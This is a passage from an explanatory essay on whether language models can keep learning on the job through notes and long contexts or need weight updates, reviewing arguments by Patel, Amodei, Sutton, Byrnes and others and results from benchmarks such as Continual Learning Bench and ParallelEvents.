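BABILong tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through a very long text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, fails somewhere between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, while two experimental designs from Google Research stay above 90% accuracy at one million tokens (Titans) and ten million (Hope). Those designs were tiny by current standards, and the researchers had fine-tuned them for the test. The result suggests that the decline in accuracy on longer texts isn't inevitable. But both designs update some of their own weights as they read, so they are weak support for the claim that frozen weights are enough.

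Amodei attributes the decline in accuracy to a mismatch between the short contexts developers train a model on and the long ones they then offer. His remedy is to train on longer contexts. "There's nothing preventing longer contexts from working," he told Patel, calling it a matter of engineering. Patel had pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. Amodei also said that he could no longer follow the technical details of serving long contexts, so his assurance carries less weight here than his statements about Anthropic's plans. Patel later took the mismatch as a warning that training on short tasks carries over poorly to long ones.

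### What the notes miss

On Wednesday the head of finance asks for the figures as early as possible after midnight. If the agent has only its summary, 2 a.m. looks arbitrary, so it moves the transfer to 12.05 and the files disappear. On Monday nobody could have known that the reason for the schedule would matter more than the schedule itself. Isabella He acknowledges that compaction has this weakness, since a detail's importance may become apparent only later.

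Supporters reply that storage is cheap, so the agent can keep the full record on disk alongside the summary and go back to it. This prevents the loss only if the agent thinks to look. The request doesn't mention servers or lost files, so an agent that doesn't already suspect a problem has no reason to search.

Here the answer is that the short notes should supply the cue, for instance "read the transfer log before changing any schedule". *When Memories Get Good* concedes that writing such notes is hard. The model has to tell what it learned in this session from what it already knew, then guess how a fresh copy of itself will respond to a few words. The post thinks that this difficulty is the main reason why memory features worked badly at first, and that developers can train models to get better at it. After a task the model would write its notes, a new copy would attempt further tasks with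 them, and the training reward would depend on all the results. In its simplest form that would be

reward = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − cL

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores on successive tasks, L is the length of the notes and c sets the penalty for length. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but about one in ten would come from an unrelated field, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

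The post presents this as an untested sketch. It looks feasible because it needs only a longer chain of tasks, not a new kind of training. The post mentions in passing that the length penalty may lead the model to write notes too dense for people to read. The firm would then lose one of the main advantages of notes over weights, which is that people can check them.

A harder objection is that much skill never gets written down. Patel employs video editors who spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. Amodei told him that a future agent could do their job by studying earlier interviews, the audience's reactions and the edit history, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. Patel objected that when he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a "seven-out-of-ten job", and he cannot help it improve as he would an employee.

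Amodei's suggestion is stronger than it may look because it doesn't require putting the skill into words. Models can learn in context from examples, such as an editor's past decisions. Patel's imaginary saxophone students had only written advice from earlier students, whereas a model could have recordings of every attempt, though it might still not play well. Dan Biderman of Engram, which sells an alternative to relying on context and notes, says on Sequoia Capital's podcast that people who return to work the next day bring "some new intuition" about where to look, as well as their notes.

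Amodei answered the complaint about clips by pointing to coding. He said that unfamiliarity with the codebase isn't among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code. Patel replied that coding is a special case because the codebase serves as a memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as a concession that when the knowledge is written down, a model can get everything a person would have to learn on the job by reading it. Patel then cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. The study predates the tools Amodei was describing, and he runs the company that sells them. Even if he is right about coding, firms that do other kinds of work would have to record far more of it before the same approach could succeed.

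It is also unclear how much new material a model can connect. Using any one of a hundred notes is easier than building an idea on forty of them at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning mostly recombines concepts the model already has and can't form fundamentally new ones. It describes an experiment in which models had to learn two little-used languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. With ordinary in-context learning, they lost the first language when they were given the second, even though their weights hadn't changed. The experiment used a version of Llama 3, which is much weaker than today's best models, so it may be weak evidence about them.

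*When Memories Get Good* answers the objection by comparing models to the brain. People can hold only about ten things in mind, so they have to move everything else into long-term memory. A model that can hold a million tokens may not need to. But this comparison only covers how much a model can hold, so it doesn't answer the objection about how much of that information the model can relate.

The post's other answer is that real gains in intelligence can wait for the next model, which arrives within months. Supporters of this view therefore still rely on training to improve the weights, and deny only that each user's copy needs its own weights. The post notes that if new models arrived every day or every hour, this arrangement would work just like continual learning through weight updates. But skills that only one firm needs do not belong in weights that all customers share, so the firm's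 agent would have to relearn them from notes and examples at the start of every session.

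## The view that experience must change the weights

Critics of relying on notes say that an agent that must relearn a firm's ways every morning will never be worth as much as an employee who already knows them. They want experience to change the model's weights. Patel would keep today's language models and add weight updates, as would Dorovatas and colleagues. Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, who both helped found modern machine learning, would build a different kind of learner. Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that a model trained to imitate people can't pick up their way of learning.

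### Why Patel still employs editors

By June 2025 Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts and pick clips for his podcast. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, and thought a new employee might start lower but would improve. He thought people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years.

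Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning does change the weights, but Patel didn't think it resembled how his editors learn. Somebody would have to build a separate practice environment for each part of their job, whereas the editors learned just by noticing things. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), he still holds that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass text files from one session to the next.

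This view assumes that improvement on the job matters more than ability on the first day. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the 2025 essay that models failed at most useful tasks for reasons other than a lack of learning on the job. On software jobs, he said, they couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they were bad agents or got confused. His reply is weaker now, because as agents manage longer jobs, more of the remaining gap between them and an employee is likely to come from what the employee has learned.

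Greenblatt's other objection is stronger. He guesses that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, and their brains then make something like a reinforcement-learning update. An AI could do the same, using comments from colleagues and its own checks. It would learn less well this way than people do, because it judges its own work less reliably and gets less from each case, but he thinks these differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought ordinary fine-tuning plus a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, if someone made it easy to use.

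Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, described a cruder route in his reply, in which the developer fine-tunes the model again every week, and later every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, while Patel's date for even odds was 2032. In a December 2025 essay quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, and human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

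Kokotajlo's weekly rounds are periodic retraining. They would address Patel's complaint only if they trained a model on Patel's own edits and his reactions to them, since a shared model still wouldn't be adapted to his taste.

### Tasks that can be ground through

Those who expect context to be enough also expect training on checkable tasks to produce general skill. In June 2026 Patel raised a puzzle for them. Computer use had improved much more slowly than coding and maths, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy or submitted a tax return. He allows for other causes, including a shortage of good training data with images, but he thinks people underrate the need for a task to be grindable as well as checkable. A task is grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that always starts from the same state and responds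 in the same way. For a coding task, a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of some software and try to add the same missing feature. They can't all practise on the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Building imitations of Gmail and Slack takes developers a lot of labour, but Patel expects fast progress once AIs can write faithful imitations themselves. Nobody can build such an imitation of a court case, an election or a new business, where results come late and no one can restart from the same point. Patel asks whether any amount of practice in simulators would let an AI give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race than he could give himself, or turn 100 million dollars in 2002 into SpaceX.

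Patel concludes that AIs must learn such skills from small amounts of messy real experience. This follows only if skill from simulated tasks doesn't carry over, and he calls whether it does an open empirical question. His main evidence is Amodei's remark about training on short contexts, and he admits he may be reading too much into it.

Even if he is right about that, his conclusion doesn't favour weight updates over notes. By his own estimate, models are a millionth as efficient as people in training. Training on one election would barely change the weights, while a note about it could guide the next campaign immediately. Retraining on deployment data would help a developer with thousands of customers in similar situations, but it would do little for a case that happens once. Taken alone, grindability is a strong argument for learning on the job, and it supports notes slightly more than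 weight updates.

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* discusses companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. This seems too simple, because training in advance may make later learning easier. An accountant who already knows Excel, for example, learns a new firm's books faster.

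### Experience that developers don't use

Patel says that serving customers takes about 30–50% of a leading company's computing but does little to improve the model. He finds this wasteful because some of the most valuable information appears only when the model is in use: what is going on inside a customer's organization, what people there want from the model, and which mistakes it tends to make. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

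The premise is hard to dispute. The assistant could not have learned from any test written before release that the parent company's software rejects dollars. But periodic retraining would address most of this complaint. Cursor already trains on its users' reactions every few hours, and a larger developer could collect a month of sessions for its next release. The main obstacles are privacy and the lack of clear signals about which sessions went well. So the argument supports training on deployment data, but not doing it continuously or giving each user separate weights.

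Changing the weights does have one advantage that would be hard to get from notes. In his 2025 essay Patel imagined copies of a model working in many different jobs and pooling what they learn, so that one AI in effect learns every job in the world. He thought such a system might become superintelligent fairly quickly, even without a better algorithm. A million customers' notes won't fit in a context window, so a model could use only the few that a search turned up, whereas weights can combine what the notes have in common. Greenblatt cautioned that if learning from few examples needs a lot of computing, the pooling might be slower than that.

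### Compression

Patel's remaining argument bears directly on weights. A key-value cache grows with everything the model takes in, and he doesn't believe that can continue as a model learns from more and more users. He says people have no separate store that grows as they age, but instead compress what they learn, which helps them generalize. He likens a model's context to the memory of the rare people who can recite tables of random numbers years after seeing them.

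Compressing data into a rule can let a system handle cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a system sees 1,000 pairs of numbers, and the second number is always three times the first plus two. It could store all 2,000 numbers, but then it would have no answer for a first number that isn't among them. The rule works for every case and takes only two numbers to store, 3 and 2. A network with too few weights to memorize the pairs has to find something like the rule to do well on them. In what researchers call grokking, networks with room to memorize sometimes find it too, after much more training.

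But a note can also compress examples into a rule, such as "multiply by three and add two." Weights have the advantage only where neither the user nor the model can put the rule into words, such as when judging which minute of an interview will work as a clip. Weights also lose details, and a fact that came up once, like the server that drops files after midnight, is among the most likely to be lost. The comparison with people is also less straightforward than Patel suggests, because the hippocampus does seem to be a separate, fast memory store, although it too stores memories by changing connections.

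A model can also store experience in forms other than text or weights. Dorovatas and colleagues cite *Log-augmented generation* (2025), in which a model reused its past reasoning on related problems better when it stored that reasoning as key-value caches rather than summaries. So a model can keep some of what a summary loses without changing its weights.

Where the weights do need to change, the compression argument allows the training to happen later. A weekly or monthly run that included the relevant stored experience would compress it just as well as training during the working day.

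### Notes for today, weights for later

Dorovatas and colleagues keep this division in their modular memory proposal, which has three parts. The core model holds general knowledge and skills, working memory holds whatever the current task needs, and long-term memory holds facts, events and past experience. For each request, the system determines whether to look anything up and how much effort to use, then answers and selects what to store. Once the infrequent idle-time training described earlier has moved experience into the core model, the system can shrink or delete the entries it has absorbed, which frees space and reduces later lookups.

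Their reason for wanting both is that each kind of storage is good at what the other does badly:

| | Stored text | Network weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Grows with every item | Limited by the size of the network |
| Cost of finding an item | Grows with the number of items | Depends on the size of the network |
| Deleting one item | Easy | Difficult |
| Interference between items | Low | High |
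| Generalization to related cases | Limited | Strong |

They reject relying on long contexts alone, partly because of cost and accuracy. They add that retrieval is sensitive to wording and that storing raw video and other sensory data would be far too expensive for a robot. They also reject relying on weight updates alone. Each update needs careful tuning and risks forgetting. Adapters don't fully solve this, because they are hard to merge and can make forgetting worse. Updating less often reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

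The case for the slow half depends on the claim that a frozen core can't adapt to fundamental changes in its data or in what users need. The paper asserts this without testing it. A note can handle many changes in what users need, such as the firm's return to dollars. The claim is more plausible for a change that makes the core's learned patterns wrong throughout, such as a new accounting standard that alters how hundreds of items relate.

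This proposal is also the closest to current practice, because its slow updates are infrequent by design. Memory files plus a new release every few months, trained partly on what users did, would be a crude version of it. But a shared release learns from all customers at once, whereas Dorovatas and colleagues want the core to absorb the system's own long-term memory. Someone who thinks notes are enough for most practical purposes, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues, could accept nearly everything in the proposal except that step.

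### A world bigger than the agent

Sutton objects to more than the lack of weight updates. He helped pioneer reinforcement learning and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an influential essay arguing that general methods that use more computing beat methods built on human knowledge. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with the two, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that nobody would have needed the phrase "continual learning" before the present excitement, because "all learning is continual".

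They base their programme on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating its approximations, even if the world never changes. For example, suppose the world is the curve y = x² and the agent can represent only straight lines. The best single line for x between 0 and 4, judged by average squared error, is y = 4x − 2.67. If the agent spends this month between 2.5 and 3.5, that line is off by up to 1.08, while the line y = 6x − 9, which touches the curve at 3, is off by at most 0.25. Next month the agent may be near 1, where it needs y = 2x − 1. An agent that keeps adjusting its line therefore does better than one with the best fixed line, even though the curve stays the same.

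This argument holds only if the agent is too limited to represent the parts of the world that matter for its task. An agent that could represent curves would need no updates in this example. A language model is far too small to represent the whole world, but it may be large enough for monthly reports.

The example shows that something has to change, but not that it has to be the weights. A larger model with frozen weights could keep the last few points it saw in its context and draw the right line through them. The change doesn't have to last either, because an agent that has moved on to 1 doesn't need its earlier line until it returns to 3. Someone who thinks the weights must change could reasonably answer that the frozen procedure for reading the context is also an approximation, which the developer fitted to the training data. But then the case for weight updates depends on how far the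 agent strays from that data.

Periodic retraining would do in a world that moves slowly enough. If the agent moves along the curve at speed v and refits its line every T days, the error just before the next refit is

error = (vT)²

Halving the interval cuts this error to a quarter. A developer that retrains monthly loses little on tax law and a great deal on share prices. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) take a stricter view in *Position*: an agent should never stop learning after release if it can never be optimal but receives rewards that evaluate its actions. They criticize the usual practice of freezing an agent and retraining it only when its performance has declined. Their condition about rewards excludes many office assistants, which seldom receive such clear rewards.

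Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because a simulator, too, is smaller than the world. But a simulator only needs to match the world in the respects that matter for the skill being learned. Pilots, for example, learn a good deal in simulators, though they keep learning when they fly real aircraft.

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, describes Sutton's further objections that language models depend on human data, which is hard to scale, and that they model what a person would say next when they should model how the world responds to an action. Patel accepts that these gaps are real but argues that learning by imitation and learning from reward lie on a continuum. He thinks a pretrained language model is a useful starting point for learning from reward, much as fossil fuels were a necessary stage for industry. If he is right, a lab could start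 with a language model and still let it learn from experience for years.

Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. At 2 bytes each, a trillion weights would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which together draw up to 17,500 watts. Sequoia Capital also reports that Sutton sees language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence and believes the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The published experiments on that method, described earlier, mainly tested plasticity, so the claim about forgetting would need separate evidence.

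### Observation, action and a controller

In a March 2026 paper, summarized in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik object mainly to how much humans manage a model's learning. When a deployed model fails in new conditions, engineers collect data, redesign the training and rebuild the model. A toddler manages her own learning, switching between watching others and trying things out.

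Their design has three parts. System A learns from observation, by predicting what it will see or read next, as language models do in training. It scales well but can't distinguish causes from correlations. System B learns from action, by trial and error. It learns what its actions cause but needs an enormous number of attempts. System M, the controller, monitors signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and controls what to attend to, when to explore and which way of learning to use.

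In the finance team, System A might detect from old reports that the analyst accepts those with the commentary first. It couldn't tell whether the order matters to her or whether the more careful authors happened to write that way. System B could test this by sending her one report with the commentary last, and System M would decide whether the test was worth the risk of annoying her.

The agent would update A and B throughout its life, while M stayed fixed. A slower process, modelled on evolution, would improve M over millions of simulated lifetimes by favouring controllers whose agents learn quickly in varied, unpredictable surroundings. If one lifetime took an hour on one chip, a million would take that chip 114 years, and a useful lifetime would probably take much longer than an hour. The plan also needs simulators that run faster than real time, with realistic physics and social behaviour.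 Sutton and Javed would expect a controller from such a simulator to suit a world smaller than the real one, so the two proposals for a new kind of learner conflict on a central point.

The most important premise is that a system should choose for itself what to learn and how. Retraining by engineers doesn't meet that requirement, however often they do it. An agent that picked its own training examples and started a training run every night would meet much of it, even if it were a language model. The design includes weight updates, but the premise doesn't require them. Coding agents with frozen weights already alternate between reading documentation and running code, then save the result in a note. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik would have to show that this switching fails in situations unlike those in the model's training.

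### Whether a model can imitate years of learning

Byrnes thinks much of the debate treats the problem as losing track of information, when the harder problem is building new knowledge. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, which became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person spending 20 years in a career. He says no system of notes could replace the 20 years it takes a 15-year-old to become a 35-year-old expert.

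Byrnes's main argument uses a thought experiment. A deep Q network, an early game-playing system, learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, watches and learns to predict each next move. Its developer then freezes its weights and lets it play. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving as the deep Q network would. An ideal imitator that could search all possible programs would discover the learning algorithm, but a real transformer can only settle on the fixed weights that come closest. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce, in the temporary values it computes while running, the effect of a million updates to another network's weights. He argues that the only practical way to get that result is to run the learning algorithm.

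He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. A language model can also imitate someone who has spent a month on a new branch of mathematics, because its training data includes writing by people who know the subject. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to years of work in a field nobody has written about.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the limit comes from the transformer more than from imitation. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only upwards through its layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on each other. Training by reward doesn't remove this limit. A network with a suitable lasting internal state might avoid it even if it learned by imitation.

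The best reply is that a model can write down its reasoning and read it back. Each new token starts another pass through the layers, so a model with 32 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 320,000 steps in sequence, though each pass conveys its result through a single token. Another commenter argued that a model could write itself an explanation of a new concept, and that the key-value cache for that explanation would serve the same purpose as changed weights.

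Byrnes answers with a second thought experiment, in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because it must already understand matrices to follow a sentence about eigenvectors and, unlike a student's brain, its weights don't change as it reads. Nor could it follow its own notes any better than the textbooks. This slightly overstates the problem, because the cache keeps the model's earlier processing of the books. But the number of layers limits how deep that processing can go unless the model puts its results into words. The commenter still thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit it, and to try another when one fails.

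Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. A commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample, in which a model with frozen weights seemed to outperform the agent it had imitated. Byrnes suspected that the model had also been shown the agent's later, better games, much as someone who watches a friend discover a video-game boss's weak point can then beat the boss quickly without having learned how to learn. The commenter conceded the point for that result but also cited OmniRL, which trained on many small artificial worlds and then adapted to new tasks with its weights frozen, though it did not beat good specialized learners. Byrnes proposed a cleaner test, in which the imitator is shown only the early, bad games to see whether it goes on to surpass them.

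A model's success at ordinary work wouldn't persuade him because, he says, a person who had read 2 billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do programming jobs that take others eight hours. He may be right, but his argument means most current benchmarks can't provide evidence against his view.

If the argument succeeds, it rules out both notes and long contexts for learning on this scale, which makes it the strongest of these arguments for changing the weights. It doesn't rule out periodic retraining. Byrnes says that with periodic retraining, the learning would come from the code that runs the training, and his post leaves open whether that could work for language models. In the comments he is more doubtful, and expects that a closed group of models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. One reply was that AI research still offers many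 improvements that need little new understanding. Byrnes expects someone to invent real continual learning sooner or later, and models with frozen weights might help with that work.

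## Whether learning in context can replace learning in the weights

If notes and long contexts are enough, a frozen model that keeps a record of its work should keep improving at a new job. Otherwise, it should improve for a while and then level off, and a copy that trains on the same experience should overtake it. Nobody has yet run the full comparison. Researchers have tested frozen models on sequences of related tasks, and have separately compared a model that reads some information with a copy that trains on it.

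### Six jobs with something to learn

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) consists of six jobs with 301 problems in total. The problems in each job share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can work out as it goes. Two or three experts in the field checked each job for realism.

In one job, the system answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering where to find the data. After question 20, the database gains a new column with the current electronics prices. The old column remains, so queries that use it still run but return outdated prices.

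The other jobs are forecasting furniture sales for three shops while seeing only one shop's figures at a time, mapping radio transmitters that go silent for long stretches, fixing 19 bugs in two code projects, playing 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, and estimating patients' survival from five medical studies that name their variables differently.

A strong model can score well on all this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system with its memory and again with the memory wiped before every problem, and calculate

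gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Suppose two systems each answer four database questions correctly. The reward for a correct answer is 1 − q/15, where q is the number of queries. The stronger system needs three queries per question with or without memory, so its reward is 0.8 and its gain is zero. The weaker system needs nine queries per question without memory, so its reward is 0.4. With memory it needs nine, six, three and three, which raises its average reward to 0.65. That is an improvement of 0.25 out of a possible 0.6, or a gain of 42%. Only the weaker system learned, although its average reward is still lower than the stronger system's.

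### Results by model and memory method

Asawa and colleagues compared several kinds of memory, none of which changes the model's weights. Full context keeps everything so far in the context window, word for word. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it revises after each problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compact their context as it grows.

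The official leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives slightly different averages from the June paper:

| Memory method | Model | Gain, June paper | Gain, November leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
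| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only these 12 systems, so it had no results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The Claude results come from the benchmark's makers, not from Anthropic.

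Every system learned something on average, but the best, Sonnet 4.6 with full context, captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Nearly half of that came from sales forecasting. Calculated from the raw scores, its share of the available improvement was 71% in sales forecasting, between 23% and 25% in the database, radio and bug-fixing jobs, 7% in the medical studies and 3% in poker. It did best in the sales job, where it could store what it had learned in something other than prose, by saving data and code from one year to the next and fitting a statistical model to the growing record.

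Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full context beats dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE but not for Mem0. Mem0 had practically the same gain as full context with the same model in June and a higher gain on the leaderboard, though its reward was lower in both. The notepads are probably better than they look. GPT-5.4's low gain with a notepad in June is mostly due to the medical job. Its average gain over the other five jobs was about 19%, against 24% for full context. In the medical job, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of any system despite having the lowest score, because it had done even worse without notes. Asawa and colleagues ran each of these no-memory baselines only once, so small differences in gain mean little.

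### When memory does harm

A system with memory can do worse than one without. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard forced bet) over the 120 poker hands when it treated each hand as new, and 115 when it kept a notepad. Four other systems also won less with memory, though some of those differences could be due to chance. The opponents change several times during the job, so notes about one may have misled the model about the next.

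Asawa and colleagues often saw systems hold on to an early wrong belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Some systems made the opposite mistake and changed their beliefs on weak evidence. In the sales job, one agent decided that it had overestimated New York's demand for a bed frame, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it forecast that sales of the same bed frame would grow from 321 to 580 over five years. Both scores were high and neither was specific to that bed frame, so the agent was mostly reacting to noise.

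In the medical job, an agent had the right information but didn't use it. By the fifteenth problem, it had seen earlier studies that measured family history, education and a certain protein. The new data lacked these variables, so the agent decided that the 28 patient groups based on them "don't apply here", gave all 28 the same survival estimate, and scored almost nothing. A better search tool wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't think the earlier studies were relevant.

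### Do later tasks depend on earlier ones?

A sequence of tasks can't test a memory system well if nothing from the earlier tasks is useful in the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds two kinds of sequence from coding, research and reasoning tasks. In a controlled sequence, later tasks are designed to reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or ways of working. For example, an agent might write a function that cleans up dates and later need it inside a larger program. A naive sequence is put together without checking that anything carries over. The score measures how much earlier experience improves the agent's performance.

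Memory designs barely differed in performance on naive sequences but differed much more clearly on controlled ones. Shu and colleagues also found that on naive sequences, and on tasks held out from the sequence, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. So a benchmark of unrelated tasks will tend to understate how much notes can help. A controlled sequence will tend to overstate it, because in real work an earlier solution may not be useful again.

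Notes did better in other tests from 2026. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models with ten combinations of scaffold and memory over 346 rounds, and every model did better with any form of memory than with none. Adding a separate memory system to a scaffold's own memory helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates one reason stored skills can hurt. In a sequence of code repairs, it kept the stored skills the same and changed only which tasks the software retrieved them for. This change determined whether a skill that worked well on its own kind of task raised or lowered the overall result.

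These results count against the strongest claims on both sides. Frozen models improve with experience, often by a useful amount, but not reliably enough to support Lambert's prediction of something indistinguishable from human learning. The results can't show whether updating the weights would work better, because Asawa and colleagues didn't test weight updates, and the larger *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tested 17 configurations of leading models, also kept all weights frozen.

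### The same facts, read or trained in

Laboratory studies compare the two kinds of learning directly, though on much simpler material. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its context window or through fine-tuning, then asked it questions that required more than repeating the wording.

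One set of 3,600 examples describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description. In the test, the model reads one of their descriptions and chooses among four names. With the whole set in its context, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, well below the 25% it would get by guessing, because it chose names that had come after their descriptions in training.

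A second dataset, of 2,200 short documents, uses nonsense words to describe an invented world of 110 categories of animals and objects. If gruds are abmes and all abmes are rony, for example, the model should infer that gruds are rony. Putting documents in context worked better than fine-tuning for such inferences and for reversed statements, and slightly better for rephrased versions of trained facts. It hardly helped for categories with only one fact in the documents. Fine-tuning did better on reversals here than with the celebrities, probably because related facts in other documents supported the answer. The model with documents in context did better despite being given only an eighth of them, a limit set because it handled longer contexts poorly.

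Lampinen and colleagues also tested a limited kind of skill. They invented a procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, which turns 35ˣ · sin(x), for instance, into sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x), and gave the model new combinations of familiar parts. Learning in context worked better than fine-tuning when there were only a few examples, but as the number grew, its results stayed about the same while fine-tuning kept improving. Supporters of weight updates would expect this pattern from practice, although the experiment was small and preliminary.

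Lampinen and colleagues had a model read training documents in context and write out what followed from each one, including reversals and inferences. Adding this text to the training data improved fine-tuning a great deal. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the one using context, and in many cases better. Much of the advantage of context thus seems to come from working out the implications, which a system can do once, storing the results in its weights.

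The experiments covered only one model family, from 2024, and the smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on some inferences when given the information in context than when fine-tuned on it. Today's models use context much better, so the result probably underestimates what models can learn in context.

### Fictional events up to 2035

A later study, *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026), at first seems to contradict this one. The researchers, mostly at Georgia Tech, built a benchmark called ParallelEvents, which contains 41 groups of invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a World Cup. Because none of these events has happened, no model can have already learned the answers, and the facts don't conflict with what it has learned.

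Single-hop questions ask for one fact, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Multi-hop questions require the model to chain together about three facts on average. Causal questions ask what an event would lead to, which none of the facts states outright.

Their training method, Synapse, has GPT-4.1 write news articles about the events, along with questions and pairs of good and bad answers. The model trains on the articles, then learns to prefer the good answers, which include the reasoning. Some pairs reward it for admitting that it doesn't know. Zheng and colleagues compared this with two methods that put the facts in the prompt. With 542 new facts, overall accuracy was:

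| Model | Facts in context (average of two methods) | Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 74% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 79% |

Models given the facts in context did better on single facts, with about 91% accuracy. Synapse's lead came from harder questions, especially causal ones, where those models scored 33% and declined to answer 44% of the time. Nearly two-thirds of the cases where the better context method beat Synapse involved numbers. Giving the Synapse-trained model ten retrieved facts with each question removed those numerical errors and produced the best overall results.

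The choice of method mattered more than the choice between weights and context, so comparing a poor method of one kind with a good method of the other could have favored either. Ordinary fine-tuning, with LoRA or on a single layer, reached only 12%. More elaborate retrieval systems that search a network of linked facts reached only 17%, because they often failed to find the right fact and the model then declined to answer.

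This also largely reconciles the two studies. In both, plain fine-tuning did worse than context, and training did well once another step had spelled out the implications of the facts. But Synapse had also practised answering causal questions, including when to answer and when to decline, while the models using context had only the new facts. A fairer comparison would be with a model that practised on questions about other events and then read these facts in its context. Synapse's lead on causal questions might then shrink considerably.

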